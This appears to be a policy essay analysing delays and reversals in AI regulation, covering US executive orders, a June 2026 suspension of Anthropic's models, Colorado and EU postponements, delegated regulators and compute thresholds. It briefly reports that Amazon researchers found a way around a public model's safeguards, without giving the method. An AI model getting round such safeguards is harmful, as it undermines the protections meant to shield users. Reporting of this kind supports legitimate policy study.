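President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about supplies for national defence, to make developers report on the training and safety testing of very large models. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Syracuse University's *AI Policy Expert Discusses Changing Regulatory Landscape* (2025) describes the revocation alongside a major new investment in AI infrastructure. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* calls for American "global dominance" in AI and makes faster innovation its first policy pillar.

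The order had been in force for just under 15 months when it was repealed. If the repeal had been correcting an overshoot, companies would first have felt the order's delayed effects, and officials would then have seen that it restricted too much. But the Republican Party had already promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform, while agencies were still carrying out the order. The change of president explains both the reversal and its timing.

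The next change is harder to attribute to an election, because the president was the same. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". *AI Regulation in Development?*, by the law firm Haug Partners, describes the order as a possible shift away from a laissez-faire approach. The Week's *AI* quotes the journalist Tina Nguyen, who wrote that the administration had "pulled a 180" on oversight.

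More than 16 months had passed since the revocation. At the recent growth rate measured by METR, the length of task that the best models could handle would have increased about 14-fold in that time. The order also set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which suggests that officials were responding to models' new cybersecurity abilities. The order looks like a late response to a growing hazard, but whether it was also an overshoot depends on what came next.

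### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the finding to the Treasury secretary, and about 24 hours of hurried discussion followed.

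On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordering this gave no details of the security concern. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Public access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

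If the order was an overreaction, a long delay did not cause it, because only three days passed between release and suspension. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and Rasser notes that it is unclear whether any third party had checked Amazon's claims. If Anthropic is right, officials had a poor process model and responded with too much force, which regulators can do however quickly they act.

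Slow lawmaking may still have contributed indirectly. Rasser argues that the United States has no standard procedure for assessing the security risks of a frontier model, and no proportionate remedies for the risks it finds. Officials who wanted to act within a day had to use a law written for exports. They could not order a narrower fix, such as the improved filter that Anthropic later built with their help. The legal basis was also doubtful, because software on an American server does not leave the country when a foreigner uses it. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the order on 23 June. Delay in one part of government can therefore produce abrupt action in another, even though no rule has overshot in the sense of the equation.

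Anthropic's history with the government is a rival explanation. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on how the military could use its models. Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, call the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best. Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably see personal animosity as a factor. But Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, point out that the White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model that month. A feud with Anthropic doesn't explain that, although it could explain why only Anthropic is known to have received a legal order.

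Policy did not return to where it had started. Anthropic's new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, as well as staff and computing power for joint testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were calling the improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed.

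### Fast to impose and fast to undo

Biden's order and the June controls are both examples of presidential regulation. Meyer and Sitaraman (2025), in *Presidential Regulation*, use that term for cases in which a president regulates the economy directly, under powers granted by the Constitution or broad statutes, without a new law from Congress or a rule from an agency. One of their examples is the reporting duties Biden imposed on AI developers. Ramzanali and Lenhart apply the term to the June controls and the pressure on OpenAI, both of which ended within weeks, after informal negotiations.

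Presidents have good reasons to work this way. Congress is often deadlocked. Courts have become less willing to uphold ambitious agency rules, but they still defer to presidents on foreign affairs and national security. A president can also skip the usual public comment period. Meyer and Sitaraman argue that the result is less transparent, less accountable and less stable than legislation or ordinary agency rules.

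Their criticism about stability matters most for control. Presidential regulation removes much of the delay before a measure starts, but also the obstacles to reversing it. It may also weaken feedback. In his review of the article for Jotwell, a journal about recent legal scholarship, Richard Murphy stresses that the president chooses which experts and interest groups to consult. In June, officials seem to have relied heavily on one company's findings about another company's product. A comment period would have taken far too long for an emergency, but a standing panel of technical experts could have checked those findings in a few days.

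The June executive order raises the same concern. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, writes that the order rests on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking. The model review framework that followed was still unpublished in October, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered. That month, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described it as a de facto licensing system.

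### Colorado and the European Union

Colorado's AI Act requires developers and users of AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis voiced reservations when he signed it in May 2024 and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect on 1 February 2026. Companies lobbied for a narrower law, but negotiations collapsed during a special session in August 2025, and the legislature instead moved the start date to 30 June 2026.

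The legislature postponed the Act before it had applied to a single hiring decision, so the Act's effects can't have been the reason. Legislators acted on a forecast that the duties would be too costly or unclear, and the governor had predicted much the same on the day he signed it.

The EU's reversal has a similar timing. Lawmakers expanded the AI Act after the release of ChatGPT, then in 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems before they took effect. The Commission presented the postponement as part of a wider effort to simplify digital rules and make European companies more competitive, and the technical standards were also late. But the same amendment banned "nudification" apps and left the start date of the duties for general-purpose models unchanged, so the EU probably had not concluded that its rules were too strict overall.

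Both postponements were like cancelling an order in transit in the beer game. If the duties would have been excessive, postponing them prevented an overshoot. If they were needed, the hazard lasts longer and the eventual response may have to be stronger. Neither legislature could know which was true, because no company had been required to comply yet.

| Change of course | Had the earlier policy taken effect? | What preceded the change |
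|---|---|---|
| Revocation of Biden's order, January 2025 | Partly | A new president |
| New federal oversight, June 2026 | Yes, for over 16 months | Rapid growth in AI capability |
| End of the export controls, June 2026 | Yes, at once | Negotiations and a new safeguard |
| Colorado's postponement, August 2025 | No | Lobbying and failed negotiations |
| The EU's postponement, July 2026 | No, for the postponed duties | Late standards and worries about competitiveness |

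### Elections, lobbying and competition

Elections are the best-documented cause of swings in American regulation. In *Regulatory Oscillation*, Masur (2022) argues that environmental rules grew steadily stricter for 28 years after Reagan's deregulation, until Trump's first administration reversed many of them. Biden then promised to restore them. Masur expects such rules to tighten and loosen on cycles of four, eight or twelve years as the parties alternate in office. When Masur wrote, courts deferred to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, which made it easier for each new administration to change direction. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, which should make agency rules steadier but also gives presidents another reason to act directly.

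Slow rulemaking can leave a rule easier to reverse after an election. According to NYU Law's summary of their article, Bethany Davis Noll and Richard Revesz predict that much of a one-term president's important regulation will not survive a successor from the other party, because rules from the second half of the term are easy to reverse. At the average pace for an economically significant rule, an agency that started work on Inauguration Day would finish in the president's third year, when the rule is vulnerable. A faster agency could finish early enough for companies to comply and for courts to settle any challenge before the next election.

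Lobbying explains Colorado's postponement fairly well, but it doesn't clearly predict federal policy because the companies disagree. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive had called for leading companies to slow down, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta had played down the danger. Officials were divided too. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that senior members of the administration had met almost daily for months to discuss possible guardrails. Policy could reverse if the president began listening to different people, even if the hazard stayed the same.

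International competition should make a government lenient towards its own developers and strict towards foreign ones. Trump's policy in November fits this pattern. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that he warned other leaders against robust AI regulation days after his government moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. But competition doesn't explain why his government had suspended two leading American models in June.

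Statements also swing more than policy does. On 29 September, Trump promised never to stifle AI and announced a voluntary accord with AI companies that includes internal and external reviews of their technology. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, notes that the vice president praised working with companies over regulating them. Someone who counted only speeches would see a return to deregulation, even though oversight, measured by reviews, increased from June to October.

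### How to recognise a delay-driven swing

The time between reversals is a poor guide to whether delay caused them. In simple models with delay, one full swing takes roughly three to four times the loop delay, so a two-year delay would produce swings of six to eight years. Two presidential terms also last eight years, so in the United States, swings caused by delay could easily look the same as swings caused by a change of president.

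Comparing agencies would be a better way to tell whether elections or delay cause reversals. The Securities and Exchange Commission makes rules much faster than OSHA, but both answer to the same presidents. If elections cause reversals, the two agencies should change direction at about the same time. If delay causes them, OSHA's swings should be much longer and should continue while one party stays in power. Researchers could make a similar comparison for AI between the EU and China, which acts faster and has no competitive national elections.

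An overshoot also follows a particular order. Officials add measures against a problem while earlier measures against it are still pending, the measures take effect close together, evidence of excessive restriction appears, and only then do officials retreat. None of the episodes in the table follows this sequence. Interviewing the officials would not settle whether they overshot, since Sterman's players sincerely blamed customers for swings they had caused themselves.

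Most of the evidence for such a test does not exist yet, because few AI rules have applied for long enough. Even when they have, their effects may be hard to trace. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* points out that feedback from AI regulation is often delayed and indirect, and that companies may comply on paper without reducing the harm. A regulator could make the test possible by publishing a target before a rule takes effect, stating the level to which the rule should reduce harm and by what date. Without such a target, nobody will be able to check opponents' claims that the rule overshot.

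## Does it help to give power to a faster body?

A thermostatic valve would solve most of the bather's problem with the shower. It measures the water before the long pipe and adjusts the mix of hot and cold within seconds, so the bather only has to choose the temperature. Engineers call this *cascade control*, in which a slow outer loop sets the target for a fast inner loop. A legislature does something similar when it sets the aims of a law and lets an agency, a standards body or an auditor work out the details. This *delegated authority* can greatly reduce loop delay, provided the delegate is faster than the legislature and has the power to act on what it finds.

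### How fast the inner loop has to be

If a neighbour turns on a cold tap and the pressure drops, the valve corrects the mix before much hot water has entered the pipe. It can't correct for heat the water loses further along the pipe, because it measures the temperature before that loss occurs, and it can't help a bather who has chosen the wrong temperature. In cascade control, the inner loop corrects the disturbances it can measure, and the outer loop handles the rest.

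The inner loop also has to be several times faster than the outer loop, because the outer loop uses the result of its last instruction to choose the next one. If the inner loop responds gradually, 37% of the shortfall remains after one time constant. An outer controller that checks then will order a correction that is already on its way, just as the players in Sterman's beer game reordered beer that was already coming. After three time constants only 5% remains, and after five, less than 1%. Engineers therefore usually want the inner loop to be at least three to five times as fast as the outer one.

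The EU took 39 months to turn the proposed AI Act into law. By this rule of thumb, a body that fills in the Act's details should respond within 13 months, and preferably within eight. An agency like OSHA, which averaged 93 months per standard, would be much too slow, and delegating to it would make the inner loop slower than the outer one.

When a legislature delegates control of a growing hazard, the delegate's delay replaces the legislature's. If the hazard doubles every 4.3 months, the delegate's total loop delay must still be under 6.2 months for a simple response to work. The legislature's delay matters only when the aims need to change. "Models must not give expert help with biological weapons" could stay in a statute for decades, while the test for whether a model gives such help may need revising several times a year.

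### What the EU has delegated

The EU treaties provide two main routes. In a *delegated act*, the European Commission amends or supplements the less essential parts of a law. In an *implementing act*, it sets uniform conditions for carrying the law out, usually after a committee of officials from the member states has voted.

The AI Act gives the Commission several delegated powers for five years from August 2024. One lets it change the compute threshold for general-purpose models as hardware and algorithms improve. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra safety duties. The Commission normally takes four weeks of public feedback on a draft change. Once it adopts the change, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The procedure therefore lasts at least four months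 once a draft exists, compared with just over eight months for the Digital Omnibus, which needed full legislation.

The Commission appears not to have used this power yet. Its guidelines of July 2025, published two weeks before the duties began, kept the threshold at 10^25. There has been less pressure to change the threshold because individual models can be treated as exceptions without changing the rule. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it does not.

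Delegated powers don't extend to the essential parts of a law. The Commission can add a new use of AI to the Act's high-risk list if it falls within an area already listed, such as employment, but it can't add a new area or a new ban. The ban on "nudification" apps therefore had to go through Parliament and the Council, even though few people would have defended the apps.

The Act also has a remedy for late technical standards. If the standards bodies miss their deadline, the Commission can write *common specifications* in an implementing act, and a company that follows them gets the same legal presumption as one that follows the standards. When the standards were late, the EU postponed the duties instead of using this remedy, which would have moved the work to a body with more authority but fewer engineers.

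For general-purpose models, the delegate is closer to an inner loop. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises their developers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of this requires a new rule, so the AI Office can use duties that lawmakers wrote in 2023 to question a developer about a model released last week.

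Independent experts wrote the code of practice that details those duties. The Act gave companies a reason to cooperate, because the Commission could have imposed common rules by implementing act if the experts had not finished by August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under the code, each company defines its own risk levels and says which it considers acceptable, and the AI Office then judges the result. This adds a third, faster loop inside the company, but it also lets the company set much of its own target.

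### Federal hazard levels

In the United States, this power usually goes to agencies that write rules, and their speed varies enormously. Senator Mark Kelly wants a group of them to work far faster than most have done. His plan, set out in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes how, under the plan, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would sort AI into hazard levels, much as health officials set biosafety levels for laboratories. The agencies would define the safeguards for each level, test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners based inside the companies would check whether each model's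 safeguards matched its risk.

NIST has met a similar deadline before. Biden's 2023 executive order gave it 270 days to produce guidance on generative AI, and it published on the day the guidance was due. But that guidance was voluntary, whereas Kelly's levels would determine what companies had to do, so companies would have more reason to dispute the details. Six months would also use up nearly all of the 6.2 months available to a simple response, before any company has changed anything.

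A fast first edition is not enough for a control loop, because the levels will need revising. Kelly's plan sets no timetable for revisions, but Senator Maria Cantwell's outline does call for updates as risks evolve. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), NIST would set the standards, government and outside testers would examine models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm compliance. The outline had no legislative text in October, and Cantwell's staff had not settled how the government would enforce it.

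### Auditors in Illinois and California

Illinois has gone further in law with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The Act applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the Act, explains each deviation and recommends improvements (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Failing to have the audit done can cost $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

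In control terms, the auditor is only a sensor, because it can't tighten a rule or stop a release. It also measures the company against a target that the company has largely set. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further, arguing that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. The audits are also infrequent. They happen once a year, and at the recent rate, the length of task that the best models can complete grows about sevenfold between audits. The Act's incident reports, due within 72 hours, are much better suited to fast changes.

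California's SB 813 became weaker as legislators amended it. The successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the bill first let the state attorney general license private regulators for three years at a time. These regulators would have certified AI models, and if a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. A later version replaced the private regulators with a state commission that would designate verifiers. Amendments on 24 August 2026 removed the commission and its power to develop safety standards, as BSA, a software industry association, noted with approval in a letter about the bill.

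SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September, lets AI developers choose whether to hire "independent verification organizations" to audit them. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to publish criteria for these organizations by 1 January 2028 and to revise them as technology changes. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from then on, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws, while BSA's members feared a separate Californian regime.

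Neither state has its faster body yet. Illinois will start requiring audits on the day California's criteria for judging auditors are due, so the first auditors in Illinois will have little guidance from California on what makes an AI audit competent.

### The FINRA model

American stockbrokers answer to a private regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokerage firms fund FINRA, which writes rules for them, examines them and fines them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Companies would at first submit models for testing voluntarily. SiliconANGLE quotes him as expecting the tests to become a condition of release in the United States once they had proved effective.

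That month the Trump administration was considering its own version, which would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop it after companies complained about improvised interventions. The administration circulated a draft executive order, but the effort then lost momentum, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

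FINRA's rulemaking procedure is a good example of cascade control, with FINRA as the inner loop and the SEC as its supervisor. When FINRA proposes a rule, the SEC normally has 45 days from publication to approve or reject it, and never more than 240. If the SEC misses its deadline, the rule counts as approved. Some routine changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them, though the SEC can suspend them afterwards. The SEC can therefore veto rules but cannot delay them indefinitely.

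The law that FINRA enforces is harder to copy. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces both industry-written standards and statutes that Congress has built up over nearly a century. An AI body created by executive order would have no comparable statute to enforce and no experienced agency above it. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) accepts a narrow role for such bodies within public oversight. The SEC knows a great deal about brokers but very little about testing AI models, so it might approve an AI body's rules on time without being able to judge them.

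### Making the agency itself faster

A legislature can also keep the same delegate and shorten its procedure. American agencies may skip the proposal stage if they have "good cause", for example because waiting would be impracticable. They then issue an *interim final rule*, which takes effect before they ask for comments. The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2012 that agencies had published about 35% of major rules without a proposal between 2003 and 2010. The agencies often asked for comments later but did not always answer them.

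Fast rules can be easy to undo. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule on exports of advanced chips and the weights of the most capable closed models. Companies were due to comply from 15 May, but on 13 May the next administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

OSHA has an emergency procedure too. On 9 September 2021 Biden announced that large employers would have to make their staff get vaccinated against COVID-19 or take weekly tests. OSHA published the rule eight weeks later, on 5 November, whereas it takes almost eight years on average to issue a standard. The Supreme Court blocked the rule ten weeks after publication because it thought Congress had probably not given OSHA the power to make it.

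ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini and wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. Its general counsel told staff that the rules only had to be "good enough". This may save less time than it seems, because drafting is only part of the work. Much of OSHA's work before a proposal, for example, is gathering evidence in workplaces. A language model can summarise that evidence and sort public comments, but it can't inspect a workplace. If officials check a fluent draft less carefully, they may also lose the time they saved to court challenges.

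Deadlines are the older remedy, and their record is mixed. A 1985 study by two environmental policy institutes found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had met only about 14% of the deadlines Congress set for it. OSHA, however, finished standards faster when it had a deadline. Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell's *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008) argues that deadlines also change what an agency works on, because staff put off other tasks to meet them. In the EU, the Commission missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

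Deadlines can also make decisions worse. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) just before its review deadlines later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, but Carpenter's team found the same pattern in a fuller study in 2012. A six-month deadline for AI hazard levels could lead to similar last-minute decisions.

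### The hazardous waste hammers

In 1984 Congress put stronger pressure on the EPA. It banned companies from disposing of hazardous waste on land, in stages, with each ban taking effect on a fixed date unless the EPA had by then set standards for treating the waste first. Lawyers call such a default a *hammer* because it falls automatically if the agency is late. Companies usually benefit from delays to rules that would burden them, but here delay threatened them with a total ban, so they too wanted the EPA to finish.

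The EPA had missed most of its earlier deadlines, but it issued a rule for each of the five groups of waste by its date, between November 1986 and May 1990. For two of the groups, however, Congress had chosen a softer default. If the EPA set no standard, companies could keep using certain better-built landfills as long as they certified that no practical treatment was available. The EPA left many wastes in those groups under this default until the last date, when the full ban would have applied. It signed the final rule that day and gave companies three more months to comply. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down parts of that rule that let companies dilute some wastes instead of treating them.

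Congress used a different hammer for food labels in 1990. If the FDA had not finished its rules by 8 November 1992, its proposed rules would become final. The FDA missed the deadline because two government departments disagreed, so the proposals counted as final until it issued the finished rules in January. This default caused less disruption than a ban, since the FDA had written it and the public had already commented on it, but it also put less pressure on the agency.

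Kornbluh recommends hammers for AI and cites the hazardous waste law. The hard part is choosing the default that takes effect if the agency misses its deadline. If it is mild, companies gain by slowing the agency down. If it is as severe as a ban on new models, legislators may postpone it before it takes effect, as they did with ordinary duties in Colorado and the EU. A middle course would make each company's published safety framework legally binding until the agency finishes its own standards. Without a hammer, the default is that nothing changes when the deadline passes. The programmers of the chemical reactor Leveson describes made the same choice when they told the computer to leave the controls as they were after a fault.

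### Capture, expertise and public comment

People who object to delegation usually begin with *capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A letter to the Senate from ARI (2026) and other groups insists that government, not AI companies, should set binding standards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies, which, before the 2008 financial crisis, took fees from the firms whose securities they rated. It notes that FINRA's board must have more public members than industry ones. But FINRA has asked the SEC to allow an industry majority, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026).

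Better contracts can reduce the problem. SB 813 forbids verifiers to accept fees that depend on the result, and the Illinois law requires auditors to screen for conflicts of interest, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither rule stops an auditor from going easy on a client to win next year's contract. To address that incentive, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat in which they assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. In Congress, a bill from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy would similarly have the government assign testers to AI companies, Kornbluh reports. An AI audit requires more judgment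 than a chimney reading, so rechecking would be harder, but assigning the auditor would be just as easy.

The main argument for delegating to private bodies is that the government lacks expertise. Kornbluh puts the budget of the federal AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with $2.1 billion for the FDA's oversight of drugs. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), that there is a serious case for private experts because the government knows less than the laboratories and moves too slowly. He adds that audited self-regulation has failed repeatedly. A private body can pay better than a ministry, but it recruits from the same small group of people, many of whom work for the companies it would test. Higher salaries also won't quickly produce a settled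 science of testing frontier models, which the Council on Foreign Relations warns does not exist.

Skipping public comment saves months but loses information and may reduce trust. The best example of fast consultation is the EU's code of practice, whose drafters consulted about 1,000 participants and still finished in under ten months. They took comments on each successive draft and did not have to prepare every answer for court review. An agency could do something similar for small updates by consulting a standing panel of outside experts, companies and civil society groups, and keep the full procedure for changes to the rules' aims.

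### What American courts allow

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so an agency that stretches an old law to cover AI is now more likely to lose in court. The ruling has less effect on a new law that delegates openly. The Court said that a statute can still give an agency discretion, and judges then check whether the agency stayed within its limits and gave good reasons. A law that says "NIST shall set hazard levels and revise them every six months" would be far safer in court than one that imposes a vague duty to keep AI safe.

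Private delegates face a separate limit because courts expect government agencies to supervise them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company helps to calculate the charges, because the Federal Communications Commission keeps the final say. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that courts have tied FINRA's legitimacy to SEC supervision. A private AI regulator could therefore test models and recommend limits quickly, but its most drastic decisions would have to wait for a government agency to review them.

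According to Kornbluh, the Supreme Court has now allowed the president to dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. Fixed terms therefore might not protect a new AI commission from presidential control, and a faster agency under that control could also reverse its rules faster after an election. Kornbluh proposes writing specific duties, firm deadlines and automatic defaults into the statute and letting citizens and state attorneys general enforce them. This makes the law harder to ignore but also harder to update. Congress could make updates easier by writing the duty to revise the standards into the statute and leaving their content to the agency.

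### Which delays remain

Delegation saves the most time at the adopting stage and much less elsewhere.

| Stage | What a faster body can save | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Examiners inside a company can see a new ability before release | Someone has to invent a test for it |
| Deciding | No new bill for each change | New aims go back to the legislature |
| Drafting | Little, unless the body has its own experts | Gathering evidence that will survive a challenge |
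| Adopting | Months of scrutiny instead of years of negotiation | Comments, supervision and lawsuits |
| Technical standards | A small expert group can work in months | Consensus among many parties |
| Compliance | Almost nothing | Companies have to change their systems |
| Enforcement | Direct orders under existing powers | Investigations and appeals |

CEN and CENELEC were themselves delegates. Delegating to bodies that need agreement among so many countries moved the delay without removing much of it.

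Setting up a delegate takes time too. Illinois allows almost 18 months between signing its law and the start of the audit duty, and California allows nearly 16 months just to publish its criteria. A delegate can't respond to dangers that arise before it exists, so a government that waits for a crisis before creating one will have to rely on the slower legislature during that crisis.

Even a body that already has the power to make rules would struggle to write them fast enough for a hazard that doubles every 4.3 months. An EU delegated act takes at least four months after drafting. If drafting took two months, only about a week of the 6.2-month limit would be left for noticing the problem and for companies to comply. Orders to individual companies are quicker because they need no new rule. Italy's data protection authority, for example, acted against OpenAI under a law that was already five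 years old. A legislature that wants a quick response would therefore do better to give a technically competent supervisor standing powers to inspect, demand fixes and restrict a particular model, with prompt court review, than to rely on faster rulemaking alone.

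## Can a rule be written to adjust itself?

An *adaptive rule* contains its own procedure for changing. This can remove years of loop delay, but the rule also repeats its designers' mistakes automatically until somebody corrects them. In 1972 the United States Congress linked Social Security pensions to consumer prices, and since 1975 they have risen with inflation without a new vote. But the first formula counted inflation twice for people who had not yet retired, which made their future pensions grow much too fast, and Congress had to replace it in 1977.

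### What makes the rule change

| What sets off the change | Example | Delay it removes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calendar | A review every five years | Deciding to look at the rule again | Officials who do the review and act on it |
| A measured quantity | Pensions that rise with prices | Deciding, drafting and adopting each change | A measure that keeps tracking the problem |
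| An event | Extra unemployment benefits once unemployment passes a set level | Drafting and adopting, because the duties already exist | Foreseeing the event and recognising it |
| A stated outcome | A building code that requires dry walls but doesn't say how to build them | Rewriting the rule when methods change | Seeing the outcome soon enough |

Calendar rules differ in what happens if nobody acts. If a review is skipped, the old rule stays in force, whereas a rule with a *sunset clause* expires unless legislators renew it. The US ban on assault weapons expired this way in 2004. A sunset clause forces a decision, but it is risky for a growing hazard because a deadlocked legislature would let the safeguard lapse just when the hazard is largest.

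Scheduled reviews also add delay. If officials review a rule every five years, an average of two and a half years will pass before they have to consider a change in the technology. At the recent rate, the length of task that AI models can complete would grow about 126-fold in that time. With yearly reviews, the average delay would be six months and the growth 2.6-fold.

Rules that state an outcome can last a long time, but only if failures show up quickly. In 1991 New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with a code that set out how buildings had to perform. Builders began using new kinds of cladding and untreated timber, and many of the houses leaked. The rot took years to appear. By 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected. The EU AI Act's general duties for high-risk systems also state only goals, which moved the drafting delay to the standards bodies.

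### How a fixed compute threshold drifts

Most laws on frontier AI decide whom they cover by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. For a language model, this is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer can calculate this before training begins, so applying a compute threshold doesn't require waiting for test results.

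But the EU's threshold of 10^25 does not adjust automatically, and training runs have grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in the year lawmakers agreed on that number, used about twice the threshold amount of compute, and that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, used about 46 times the threshold amount. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above the threshold and another 22 that might be.

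Two groups have forecast how many models fixed thresholds will capture. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected how much compute developers would use for training and how they would divide it among models of different sizes. A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made a similar projection for "notable" models, such as highly cited ones or the best of their kind.

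| Threshold | Forecast by | Date | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| 10^26 FLOP | Epoch AI | Start of 2027 | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| 10^26 FLOP | Epoch AI | Start of 2030 | About 235 (61 to 528) |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% confidence intervals, while Epoch AI's run from a scenario in which investment stalls to one in which it booms. Both groups expect the number of models added each year to keep rising. A regulator might face more models than Epoch AI predicts, because Epoch AI counts a model and the later versions built on it as one model.

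In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. The EU unit that evaluates such models had 36 staff in July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If the unit stayed that size, each person would have three to eight models to cover by the end of 2028 under Kumar and Manning's forecast, although old models would need less attention than new ones.

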